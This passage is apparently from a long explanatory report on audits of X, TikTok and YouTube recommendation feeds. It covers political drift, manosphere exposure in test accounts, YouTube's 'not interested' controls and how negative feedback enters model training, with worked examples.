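The difference in ratings is small and does not mean that people wanted no politics. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts, so few resembled a new user with three hobbies. The chronological feed of someone who follows only woodworkers would contain almost no political tweets for comparison.

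Milli and colleagues ranked a feed by users' stated preferences, and it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the opposing side. A woodworker who wants no politics and a campaigner who wants only one side's politics would both benefit from such a feed, but the campaigner's would become more one-sided. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included more tweets from the other side that people were happy to see.

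### When ranking reduces politics

Other audits have found a more moderate feed. Ye and colleagues cite research in which Twitter's algorithm tended to show partisan users centrist content, and other work in which it showed people a more varied mix of political content. Some audits also found fewer links to outside websites in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which may mean less news from publishers. Ye and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because X changed its algorithm.

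The results may also differ because the users were different. Suppose half of everyone's ranked feed comes from followed accounts and half from strangers, and 30% of the strangers' posts are political. For a campaigner whose followed accounts post about politics 80% of the time, ranking reduces the political share from 80% to 55%. For a woodworker whose followed accounts never mention politics, it raises the share from zero to 15%. Auditors would therefore conclude that X demotes or promotes politics depending on which group they studied, even though the algorithm treats both groups the same way.

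X's code also contains several rules that could reduce political posts from strangers. The August version multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a setting for brand-new users, off by default, that multiplies those scores by 0.00001 instead. This would nearly eliminate strangers' posts for new users who follow enough active accounts. By December, according to Mick, a post that X had labelled as insulting people could no longer reach the For You feeds of users who didn't follow its author. The post calling Harris an "airhead" might therefore not reach those users now.

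X added a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections to comply with the country's electoral law. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the filter removes certain posts from recommendations but treats posts from followed accounts differently. Brazilian users may therefore have seen fewer election posts from accounts they didn't follow during the campaign, regardless of their hobbies or how many replies the model predicted.

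## How far TikTok and YouTube feeds drift toward or away from politics

The accounts used to test X in 2024 declared a few interests and then did little else, so X had almost no behaviour to learn from. Most audits of TikTok and YouTube use accounts that search, watch or like, so researchers can follow drift, the gradual change in what a feed recommends as an account's history grows. A feed can drift toward politics, away from it, or toward one political side without showing more politics than before.

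### Teenage fans of sport, gyms and games

Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024), in *Recommending Toxicity*, came close to testing whether a hobby leads to contested political content. The Dublin City University team set up ten accounts on ten blank phones, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. On each platform, the team used two accounts, one for a 16-year-old and one for an 18-year-old, to look for sport, gym and video game content. It used another two to look for content from the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist groups and influencers such as Andrew Tate. The fifth was a control with no particular interest.

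Each account scrolled through 400 recommended videos in eight rounds of 50. Between rounds, the researchers searched for something related to the account's interest, then watched and liked the top five results.

| Account | First manosphere video | Toxic share of last round |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, sport and games, age 16 | 8 min 49 s | 64% |
| TikTok, sport and games, age 18 | 14 min 45 s | 88% |
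| TikTok, manosphere, age 16 | 10 min 6 s | 58% |
| TikTok, manosphere, age 18 | 25 min 4 s | 76% |
| Shorts, sport and games, age 16 | 17 min 27 s | 60% |
| Shorts, sport and games, age 18 | 2 min 1 s | 72% |
| Shorts, manosphere, age 16 | 8 min 10 s | 78% |
| Shorts, manosphere, age 18 | 1 min 54 s | 88% |

On TikTok, the sport accounts were shown manosphere videos sooner than the accounts of the same age that searched for them, so the searches probably had little to do with the first exposure. On Shorts, both 18-year-old accounts received manosphere videos before the researchers searched for anything. YouTube had little information about these accounts beyond their registered age and sex, so sport cannot explain what it showed them.

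The figures for the last round have a different problem, because the researchers watched and liked every manosphere, racist or anti-LGBTQ video a feed offered, even on the sport accounts. Over seven rounds of searching, they liked about 35 videos on each sport account's hobby. Over the whole test, 36.6% of the recommendations to TikTok's sport accounts were toxic, or about 146 videos per account. If the researchers liked all of these, they liked about four toxic videos for every one about sport or games. The last round therefore shows what a feed recommends to a boy who enjoys Andrew Tate clips, whether or not he likes football.

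How much of this content counts as political depends on how the videos were coded. Baker and colleagues counted four kinds of video as toxic: "alpha" masculinity, misogyny, reactionary right-wing commentary and conspiracy theories. The largest category on both platforms was "alpha" masculinity, which included videos promoting dominance, physical strength and stoicism. Some of these may be close to ordinary gym motivation. Right-wing commentary, the most plainly political category, made up 11.2% of TikTok's recommendations and 3.5% of Shorts'.

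Political videos reached the sport accounts on TikTok. The 18-year-old's feed began with clips of Tate showing off wealth and started to include Donald Trump after about 45 minutes. The 16-year-old's feed switched abruptly to anti-transgender videos after about an hour. By then, though, both accounts had been liking manosphere videos, so this is better evidence that TikTok leads users to politics from manosphere videos than from sport.

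Each combination of platform, age and interest had only one account, so chance could also explain many of the differences in the table. A stronger test would use several accounts for each hobby and have them scroll past contested videos.

### Three measures of drift

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 test accounts for up to 16 days. The accounts simulated an interest in US politics, vaccination, climate change or the belief that the earth is flat. Cooking served as a neutral topic for comparison.

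The language model GPT-4.1 classified each video as matching the account's topic and stance or not, using the video's description and audio transcript. The account watched matching videos in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped all others after a second or two. On 350 videos the researchers had labelled by hand, the model got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90%.

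The audit distinguishes three kinds of drift. Preference-aligned drift is a change in how much of the feed matches the account's interests. Polarisation-topic drift is a change in the balance between the polarising topic and cooking, and polarisation-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of the polarising topic. For each half-hour of viewing, the quantities can be written as:

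share of interest = (P + N) / (P + N + U)

topic balance = (P − N) / (P + N)

stance balance = (S − O) / (S + O)

P is the number of videos on the polarising topic, N the number on cooking and U the number on anything else. S and O are the numbers of polarising videos that support and oppose a position. For US politics, S is the number of right-leaning videos and O the number of left-leaning ones. The two balances run from −1 to 1.

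Suppose half an hour of viewing contains 30 political videos, 45 cooking videos and 25 others. The share of interest is 75% and the topic balance is −0.2. If 6 of the political videos lean right and 24 lean left, the stance balance is −0.6. A week later, the feed might contain 65 cooking videos and 10 political ones, of which 2 lean right and 8 lean left. The share of interest and the stance balance are unchanged, but the topic balance has fallen to −0.73. An audit that measured only stance would miss the two-thirds drop in political videos.

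### Cooking against politics

One group of 32 accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 on a polarising topic. Videos on these two subjects soon made up about 70% of their feeds, and nearly all of these were about cooking. Only the accounts interested in US politics saw even a few videos on their polarising topic. After three days, the accounts watched another 25 polarising videos, with very little effect.

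Another 32 accounts began with only polarising videos, but they also watched and liked any cooking videos that appeared. Their feeds differed greatly by topic.

| Starting topic | Videos on that topic, eight accounts over 15 days | What the feed did |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew, then cooking overtook it after five days |
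| Vaccination | 126 | A few videos appeared early, then cooking took over |
| Climate change | 6 | The topic barely appeared |

Cooking videos settled at about a quarter of the recommendations to the politics accounts. These accounts liked the same two subjects as the politics accounts in the other group, yet one group's feeds filled with recipes and the other's with politics. The difference was whether their starting history included cooking. A hobby already in an account's TikTok history may therefore partly protect its feed from politics. However, the audit had no accounts that watched only cooking, so it can't show whether a hobby alone brings in political videos.

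Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses the topics most associated with misinformation. Competition between topics might produce the same pattern, because each cooking video an account likes brings more cooking videos and leaves less room for anything else. The researchers point out that the most common political and vaccination hashtags are about equally popular, yet the two topics fared very differently. This is evidence against popularity alone explaining the difference, although how often people use a hashtag is a weak measure of how viewers respond to the videos. There is a more direct sign of restriction for climate change, because TikTok often displayed a message that the topic was unavailable when the researchers tried out search terms.

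Other work fits the result for cooking. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Gong and colleagues in which TikTok recommended increasingly similar videos to accounts interested in food or beauty. The study found no sign that TikTok led accounts interested in war or mental health toward extreme content.

### Searching teaches TikTok more than watching

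To study comments, Yan and Wu needed accounts that TikTok recognised as left-leaning or right-leaning. In a pilot, their accounts passively watched many election videos from one side, but this did not produce a meaningful political slant in the feed.

The researchers then had 20 accounts search for well-known partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each of five channels a day. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommendations were political and its own side appeared more often than the other. Seventeen accounts passed, thirteen after three days and four after one or two more. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts that passed leaned left and 5% leaned right. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% leaned left.

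For the woodworker, this suggests that searching for a candidate affects the feed more than watching a campaign clip to the end. Someone who looks up a politician once may give TikTok a clearer signal than someone who watches a dozen election videos. But the pilot's results don't include figures, and the search accounts repeated their searches for days, so the results may not apply to a single search.

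The slant also reached the comments to a limited extent. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw nearly the same top comments under each of 65 election videos. But on about a quarter of them, the order of the comments differed noticeably more between the two groups than within each group, so two people watching the same neutral clip can find different opinions at the top of the discussion.

Passive watching did work in a much larger audit. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created 21 accounts a week from April to November 2024, with locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then six days watching TikTok's recommendations. Three accounts a week, all in Georgia, skipped the first stage to provide a neutral comparison.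 After discarding failed runs, the team had 323 left, with more than 280,000 recommendations.

Two differences between the studies might explain why only one succeeded. Ibrahim and colleagues drew their videos from a small set of party-aligned channels, which may have made the pattern easier for TikTok to learn than a random selection from many channels would have been. They also used TikTok's phone app, whereas Yan and Wu used its website.

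Political recommendations jumped as soon as the partisan accounts finished their training, then declined over the week, though never to the level of the neutral accounts. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own description of the project, explains that the accounts watched whatever TikTok served, so each dance clip or recipe diluted their political history. The accounts in the audit by Pecher and colleagues received a steady supply of politics, but they skipped anything that didn't match their interests and liked whatever did, which kept the political signal strong.

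### A tilt to the right in 2024, then to the left

Republican accounts in the 2024 audit received about 11.5% more content aligned with their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Nearly all of that difference came from videos attacking the account's own party, which made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw and 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

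Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain the Republican tilt, since Republican videos might have drawn more views and likes. They built 48 models that chose videos by public measures such as likes, comments, shares and follower counts. None produced a Republican tilt as large as the one they had observed.

An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), also considered engagement that only TikTok can see. To explain the tilt, the gap between the parties on such a hidden measure would have to be 98 times the gap in likes. The strength of this evidence depends on how large the gap in likes was, and likes may be a poor guide to how long people watch.

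The team also checked whether Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans do with Democratic ones, which would lead collaborative filtering to recommend Republican videos to more Democrats. They found no sign of this in the comments. Republican-aligned comments made up 13.4% of those under Democratic videos, and Democratic-aligned comments made up 10.3% of those under Republican videos, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most viewers never comment, though, so viewing habits could still differ between the parties.

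The training videos are a more serious concern. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. People who follow a senator probably watch different things from people who follow a commentator, so TikTok's recommendations may reflect that difference as well as party. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which matching the channels on followers and likes can't remove.

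In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues found the opposite tilt, toward the left. They started four accounts on equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning political videos and had them keep watching and liking both. Roughly 85% of the political videos in the accounts' feeds leaned left at the start and 90% nine days later (stance balances of about −0.7 and −0.8). Accounts that started with only one side showed no such drift and mostly received more of that side.

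The search terms for these accounts were all about Trump, such as "Donald Trump achievements" on one side and "Donald Trump controversies" on the other, so the leftward tilt may mostly be a surplus of criticism of Trump. Both audits would then fit a pattern in which attacks on whoever is in power do best, since the Democrats held the White House in 2024 and Trump held it in January 2026. This is only a guess from two audits with different methods. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain their result, and that only an audit lasting months could show a long-term tendency.

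### A hundred thousand viewers who did not exist

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), the largest audit of YouTube, trained 100,000 test accounts to resemble viewers in five groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 videos from its group for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage and followed a trail of 20 "up next" recommendations.

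To place videos on a left-right scale, they looked at who had shared each one on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video shared by people who followed 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones would score 0.5 on a scale from −1 (very left) to 1 (very right).

The first video on the YouTube homepage was very left 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts and very right 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, these figures fell to 33.6% and 48.0%. The recommendations clearly reflected each account's leaning, but they were more mixed than the videos the account had watched.

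YouTube recommended videos from other channels with the same political leaning to accounts trained on a single news channel. Only 21 of the 176 homepage videos recommended to accounts trained on Fox News came from Fox News, but the first recommendation was almost always right-leaning.

Drift along the recommendation trail was modest. By the end, the share of very-right videos had risen by 37% for very-right accounts, but the share of very-left videos had not risen comparably for very-left accounts. Videos that matched an account's leaning became only slightly more extreme, moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left.

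Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, but 36.1% of accounts came across at least one of them. Small chances add up over many steps. With a 2% chance at each of 20 steps, about a third of accounts would come across at least one such channel.

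### Opposite tilts on the same site

Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing tilt. Their centrist accounts received more right-leaning than centrist or left-leaning videos, and accounts trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right content received mostly right-leaning ones. The same year, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, reported the opposite. (Several of this team later worked on the TikTok audit.)

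Researchers ran 360 YouTube accounts between December 2022 and January 2023. On the homepages of 272 accounts that had not yet watched anything, news and politics made up only 3% of recommendations. Of those videos, 51% came from the centre, 42% from the left and 6% from the right. In contrast, the feeds of new X accounts that the Wall Street Journal tested in October 2024 were about half political.

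Each account then watched 30 videos of one political class. After one left-wing video, 78% of the classified recommendations were left-wing, while after one far-right video, 50% were far-right and many of the rest were moderately right-wing. Overall, the recommendations moved accounts away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right.

The two teams classified videos differently, which might explain some of the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues used existing lists of political channels and left out all other channels. Haroon and colleagues could assign a political slant to any video that enough people had shared on Twitter, whatever its subject. The invented homepage below has 20 videos.

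| Videos | Number | By channel list | By Twitter audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 6 | Left | Left |
| Right-leaning news | 4 | Right | Right |
| Hunting and truck repair | 6 | Not counted | Right |
| Pop music | 4 | Not counted | Centre |

According to the channel list, 60% of the classified videos lean left, while the Twitter measure puts 50% on the right and 30% on the left. Both describe the same homepage correctly, but they measure different things. The Twitter measure counts videos about a hobby with a conservative following as right-leaning, even if nobody in them mentions politics.

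Neither team tested whether this explains the conflict, and other differences may matter too. Haroon's accounts watched 30 seconds of each video, while Ibrahim's watched equal numbers of short, medium and long ones. Ibrahim's team also chose videos in proportion to their views, and the left-wing videos in its YouTube collection had the most views.

### The viewer's part and the recommender's

A test account that always accepts the next recommendation shows what would happen to a viewer who made no choices. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* summarises a study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues of what more than 300,000 real people watched. Those who watched a lot of radical content on YouTube tended to seek it out on other sites as well. Over a viewing session, political videos of all kinds, from far left to far right, became less common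 as people moved toward subjects other than news.

The researchers also traced how viewers reached far-right videos. Another YouTube video came immediately before 36% of views, while nearly 55% came from outside links, searches or the YouTube homepage. They took this as evidence against the recommender being the main cause, but the homepage is itself full of recommendations, which weakens this evidence. Viewing records alone also can't fully separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own choices.

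In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues had several test accounts replay the same real person's viewing history. One account then watched the videos that the person went on to choose, while the others followed a fixed rule, such as always taking a recommended video. Because the accounts started with the same history, a later gap between them reflects the difference between the person's choices and the recommender's.

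On average, accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real viewers had. The gap was largest for people who watched the most partisan content. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, but the homepage took longer to change.

This result agrees with Haroon's audit more than the headlines suggest, because the recommendations in that audit were also less one-sided than the viewing that produced them. Selective exposure therefore seems to have narrowed what heavy partisan viewers on YouTube saw more than a filter bubble did. The comparison is less informative about a woodworker with no political history, who has no partisan habit for the recommender to moderate.

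All of these YouTube studies predate 2025, and YouTube may have changed its system since. Pecher and colleagues describe a newer audit of Shorts, in which Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) started with videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election and found that recommendations quickly moved to entertainment and other non-political subjects. The Dublin accounts on Shorts had moved steadily into manosphere content about a year earlier, but they liked that content whenever it appeared, and Andrew Tate clips are entertainment as well as an argument about women.

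### Telling the account from its behaviour

Audits often vary an account's attributes, such as its age or sex, along with its behaviour, or hold an attribute fixed without checking whether it matters. The Dublin test varied age and interest but had no female accounts. Ibrahim's TikTok accounts were all aged 22 to 24. To separate the effects of attributes and behaviour, researchers need to pair each behaviour with each set of attributes.

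| | Watches sport | No particular interest |
|---|---|---|
| Registered as male | 12% | 11% |
| Registered as female | 5% | 4% |

An interest in sport adds one percentage point, and being registered as male adds seven. Researchers who compared only a male account interested in sport with a female account that had no interests would find an eight-point gap and might attribute all of it to sport. The risk of this mistake seems real, because the two Dublin accounts received manosphere videos on Shorts before searching for anything.

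Age may affect recommendations less than sex does. A 2022 study by Reset Australia, whose method the Dublin researchers adapted, found that YouTube made no distinction between underage and adult male accounts. Pecher and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xue and colleagues that found no difference between youth and adult accounts in exposure to harmful content on TikTok.

Missing data can distort an audit too. Ibrahim and colleagues could classify only the TikTok videos with English transcripts, about 26% of recommendations, though a check suggested that these were representative. The data that platforms give researchers can also be incomplete. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded everything that TikTok and Instagram recommended to two test accounts around elections in Germany and the United States. Up to about half of those posts were missing from the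 platforms' official research tools. A researcher using only those tools to measure drift could mistake missing posts for a change in the feed.

In 2025, several of Pecher's colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok and reported that the findings reproduced poorly and held only for a short time, so even a careful audit may soon be out of date.

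## YouTube's "not interested" button

The test accounts on TikTok and YouTube watched, liked or scrolled past the videos in their feeds, but none marked a recommendation as unwanted. On YouTube, viewers can do this by choosing "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" from the menu beside each recommended video, by disliking a video, or by deleting it from their watch history. All four are forms of negative feedback, meaning signals that a user does not want an item.

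Two audits measured how well these signals worked in 2022. "Not interested" was the weakest of the four in one audit, preventing 11% of unwanted recommendations, and the strongest in the other, where it removed 88%.

### What 22,722 volunteers rejected

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the larger audit, *Does this button work?*, in 2022. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four signals. In a control group, pressing it sent nothing, and another group did not get the button.

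Mozilla paired each rejected video with every later recommendation to the same person and counted the recommendation as "bad" if the two were too similar. For example, one participant rejected a Fox News clip of Tucker Carlson talking about Justin Trudeau, and YouTube later recommended another Carlson clip from the same channel. Research assistants rated about 44,000 pairs.

| Signal sent | Bad recommendations prevented |
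|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages come from pairs that were more likely than usual to be similar, and the assistants judged 22% of the pairs they rated to be bad. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that only about 2.3% of everything YouTube recommended to the control group was bad. If the 11% reduction also applied to recommendations as a whole, "Not interested" would cut bad ones from about 23 in every 1,000 to about 20, a difference few viewers would notice.

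Mozilla concluded that the controls were inadequate. But only 6,147 participants rejected anything, and they rejected about five videos each in up to seven months. Mozilla concedes that one press of a button may not be enough reason to suppress a whole topic. Participants also kept using YouTube normally, so some may have watched more videos like the ones they had rejected. People in the control group could still press YouTube's own buttons, which would make the four signals look weaker than they were.

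### Forty rounds of rejection

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, avoided these complications by using test accounts. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied news recommenders.) In August 2022, 139 accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic. The topics were the political left, the political right, the alt-right and antitheism (active criticism of religion by atheists). Each account then tried to get rid of its topic by repeating one method 40 times.

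In each of 40 rounds, an account assigned to "Not interested" pressed the button on the first homepage recommendation from a channel on its topic, then refreshed the page. If there was no such recommendation, it only refreshed, so it could have pressed the button far fewer than 40 times. The table shows the topic's share of homepage recommendations before and after the rounds.

| Method | Political left | Political right | Average change, all four topics |
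|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 28% to 10% | 26% to 2% | −88% |
| Delete from watch history | 30% to 0% | 24% to 4% | −77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 30% to 16% | 36% to 24% | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | 24% to 28% | 32% to 16% | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | 32% to 18% | 26% to 16% | −38% |
| Only refresh the page | 20% to 34% | 32% to 42% | +32% |

Each percentage for a single topic represents about 50 recommendations, ten from each of five accounts. With "Not interested", left-wing recommendations fell from 14 to 5 and right-wing ones from 13 to 1. These drops are good evidence that the button worked, but the sample is too small to show that left-wing videos are harder to remove. Before the accounts had watched anything, 6% of recommendations in the left-wing test and 9% in the right-wing test were on topic, so pressing the button repeatedly roughly undid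 the effect of watching 40 political videos.

None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. With "Not interested", the left's share there stayed at 44% and the right's went from 32% to 30%. This may be because, according to a YouTube help page, those recommendations depend mainly on the video now playing, whereas the homepage relies mainly on watch history. Liu and colleagues measured this only beside videos on the topic that the account was trying to remove, so the result doesn't show what would happen beside a woodworking video.

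### How 11% and 88% can both be right

The number of presses could account for much of the gap. Suppose each press of "Not interested" removes 11% of the similar videos that would otherwise appear, and the next press removes 11% of what is left. After n presses, the share remaining is:

remaining = 0.89ⁿ

Pressing the button repeatedly could have a large effect even if one press does very little. If each press removed 11% of the remaining unwanted videos, five presses would leave 56% of the original number and 18 would leave 12%, an 88% reduction. This is only an illustration, because neither audit tested whether each press removes the same share. Mozilla's 11% also isn't exactly the effect of one press, because some participants rejected several similar videos.

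The two audits also differed in what users rejected. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever bothered them, from horror clips to war footage, so one person's five rejections might concern five subjects. The test accounts rejected a single topic every time and watched nothing between rejections. Their viewing history was a few hours old, while a real viewer may have years of history that could offset the effect of pressing the button.

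The studies also measured similarity differently. Mozilla's assistants compared individual videos, while Liu and colleagues classified whole channels. If someone rejected a rant about a senator and then got a calm explainer on postal voting, Mozilla's assistants might well have called that acceptable. Liu and colleagues would have counted both videos as unwanted if they came from channels on the same political side. They would also have counted a cooking segment on a partisan channel.

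Mozilla's overall figures also combine homepage recommendations with those in the sidebar beside videos, where it found the controls slightly less effective. The 88% covers only the homepage. If the two are weighted equally, recommendations on their topics fell by about 41% for the accounts that pressed "Not interested".

Why the audits ranked the buttons so differently is less clear. "Don't recommend channel" came first in Mozilla's test but well behind "Not interested" in the other. One reason may be that a political topic is spread over many channels. After the viewing stage, left-wing videos made up 28% of homepage recommendations, and those from channels the accounts had never watched made up 26%. Blocking channels one at a time leaves many others, and all the left-wing and right-wing videos still recommended after this method was used came from channels the account had not blocked.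 Mozilla looked for close copies of a single rejected video, which are more likely to come from the same channel.

However, Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" also worked best when the rejected video and the recommended one came from different channels. The spread of topics across channels can't explain that, so part of the disagreement remains unresolved.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood how its systems work. 9to5Google quotes YouTube's statement that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* attributes the remark to Elena Hernandez, a YouTube spokeswoman. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*, YouTube replied that the tools apply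 to a particular video or channel.

This is a fair answer to anyone who expects one press to remove politics. It fits less well with the results for the test accounts, where repeated presses cleared most of a topic from the homepage, including channels where the accounts had never pressed the button. YouTube's own advice also deals with whole topics. Its British help page, *Manage your recommendations and search results*, advises viewers who see recommendations on an unwanted topic to try removing a video they once watched on it.

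The woodworker can't follow that advice, because they have never watched an election video. If correlated tastes caused the recommendation, it came from the woodworking videos they watched. Liu and colleagues' test accounts had watched 40 videos on the topic they later rejected, so the study tested whether viewers can stop recommendations based on a direct interest. Neither audit tested whether viewers can stop spillover from a hobby.

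The concern about echo chambers has some merit, and Liu and colleagues raise it themselves. A viewer could use the buttons to remove only the other side's videos, as the accounts that rejected the political right did. The concern is weaker for someone who wants less politics of every kind, since that would not tilt the feed toward either party. That person needs a setting for the whole category, like the one Meta has for political content.

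### How a dislike enters training

Many recommenders learn mainly from what people did with the items they liked. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Google changed this for a short-form content platform with billions of users. The team worked on the retrieval stage, whereas X applies its penalty for a predicted "not interested" later, at ranking.

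Their model, a neural network, turns a user's history into a vector s. Each item y has an embedding v, and the probability of recommending it depends on the inner product of the two:

p(y | s) = exp(s · v_y) / Σₖ exp(s · v_k)

The sum in the denominator covers every item k, so the probabilities add up to 1. Ordinary training adjusts the network to make p large for items that received positive feedback. Wang and colleagues added a second term for items that received negative feedback:

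L = −Σ₊ r · log p(y | s) − Σ₋ w · log(1 − p(y | s))

The first sum covers the positive examples and the second covers the negative ones, and r and w set how much each example counts. Training adjusts the model to make the loss, L, as small as possible. With w at 1, if the model gives a disliked item a probability of 0.5, that item adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 0.11, and at 0.001 it adds 0.001.

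It would be simpler to keep the ordinary term and give disliked items a negative weight, but the loss would then fall without limit as an item's probability approached zero. It would be −2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and −6.9 at 0.001. Training could keep lowering the loss this way, and Wang and colleagues warn that its adjustments can become extremely large. The new term avoids this because making an already very unlikely item even less likely barely reduces the loss.

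The negative examples change the network that all users share. Together, millions of dislikes train it on what a dislike implies. Each dislike is also recorded in that person's own history, which the network uses the next time it computes their vector.

The team tested both roles in a live experiment on the platform's homepage. Marking dislikes in users' histories, without training on them, reduced the dislike rate by 0.34%, which chance could explain. Leaving disliked items out of the history reduced it by 0.84%. Marking dislikes and training on them reduced it by 2.44%, and users' repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6%. The gains were modest partly because other components, such as the ranking models, were already responding to dislikes. The new term also can't prevent someone's first dislike of a subject.

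Dislike rates do not show how a system responds to one person's press, so Wang and colleagues also measured responsiveness with simulated users. Each simulated user consumed 49 recommended items. At the 50th, the simulation split into two versions with identical histories. In one, the user spent a long time on the item. In the other, the user did the same but also disliked it. The researchers then compared the share of the next recommendations that were similar to that item:

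responsiveness = (share after dislike − share without dislike) / share without dislike

An item counted as similar to the disliked one if it belonged to the same content cluster or, in a separate measure, came from the same creator. Responsiveness is the percentage change in the share of similar recommendations after a dislike. If that share would normally be 20% but falls to 8%, responsiveness is −60%. Over 2,000 simulations, the old model had no responsiveness of its own. Marking dislikes in the history produced a responsiveness of −22.7% by content cluster, and also training the model on dislikes brought it to −60.8%.

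The last figure is much larger than the 12% that Mozilla found for the dislike button, but it covers only one component of the system and only the next set of recommendations, before a viewer's later behaviour could weaken the effect. The experiment also trained on dislikes rather than dismissals of recommendations, so it is indirect evidence about "Not interested".

A system that learns from what users reject can also become worse at finding what they like. Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025), in *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, trained separate parts of a model on users' positive and negative histories. In Amazon reviews of toys and games, a standard model that used the whole history put the next item a user would rate poorly in its top ten 17.0% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the new model. But the new model found the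 next item a user would like only 11.1% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the standard model. On a well-known set of film ratings, the new model did better on both measures.

### Pressing the button on the election post

The woodworker's vector shows how such a cost can arise. It was (0.8, 0.5), with the second number standing for the community that shares both craft and political posts, and the election post's was (0.1, 0.9). A simple way to represent a rejection is to subtract a fraction λ of the rejected item's vector e from the user's vector u:

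u′ = u − λe

Real systems don't apply this formula directly, but Google's added loss term would push a user's vector in a similar direction. If a weak response subtracts 0.2 times the election post's vector, the woodworker's vector moves to (0.78, 0.32), and if a strong response subtracts 0.5 times the post's vector, it moves to (0.75, 0.05).

| Item | Before | After subtracting 0.2 | After subtracting 0.5 |
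|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking video | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Election post | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Jazz clip | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The weak response lowers the election post's score by almost a third, but the post still ranks above the jazz clip. If the feed has room for two items, the woodworker sees the same two as before and may conclude that the button does nothing. The strong response pushes the election post below the jazz clip, but it also lowers the woodworking video's score by nearly a quarter.

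Any item v loses λ(e · v), the strength of the response multiplied by the item's similarity to the rejected post. That similarity is 0.82 for the election post itself, 0.45 for the woodworking video and 0.03 for the jazz clip. The woodworking video therefore loses more than half as much as the election post, because the two share an audience. Another woodworking video, whose viewers never share political posts, would have zero as its second number and lose very little. So a strong response does the most damage to videos from the community that brought the election post into the feed.

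Watching more videos can also undo the effect of pressing "not interested". Suppose each new woodworking video adds a tenth of its own vector, (0.09, 0.04), to the woodworker's. Starting from (0.75, 0.05), six more videos bring the election post level with the jazz clip, and the seventh puts it ahead again, even though the woodworker has done nothing political in the meantime.

One of Mozilla's participants had a similar impression and wrote that "eventually it always comes back". On average, however, the buttons' effectiveness did not change significantly over time, and the rate of bad recommendations generally fell in the weeks after a rejection. Changes in people's tastes and in which videos are popular may hide a rebound for some users.

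### Few presses to learn from

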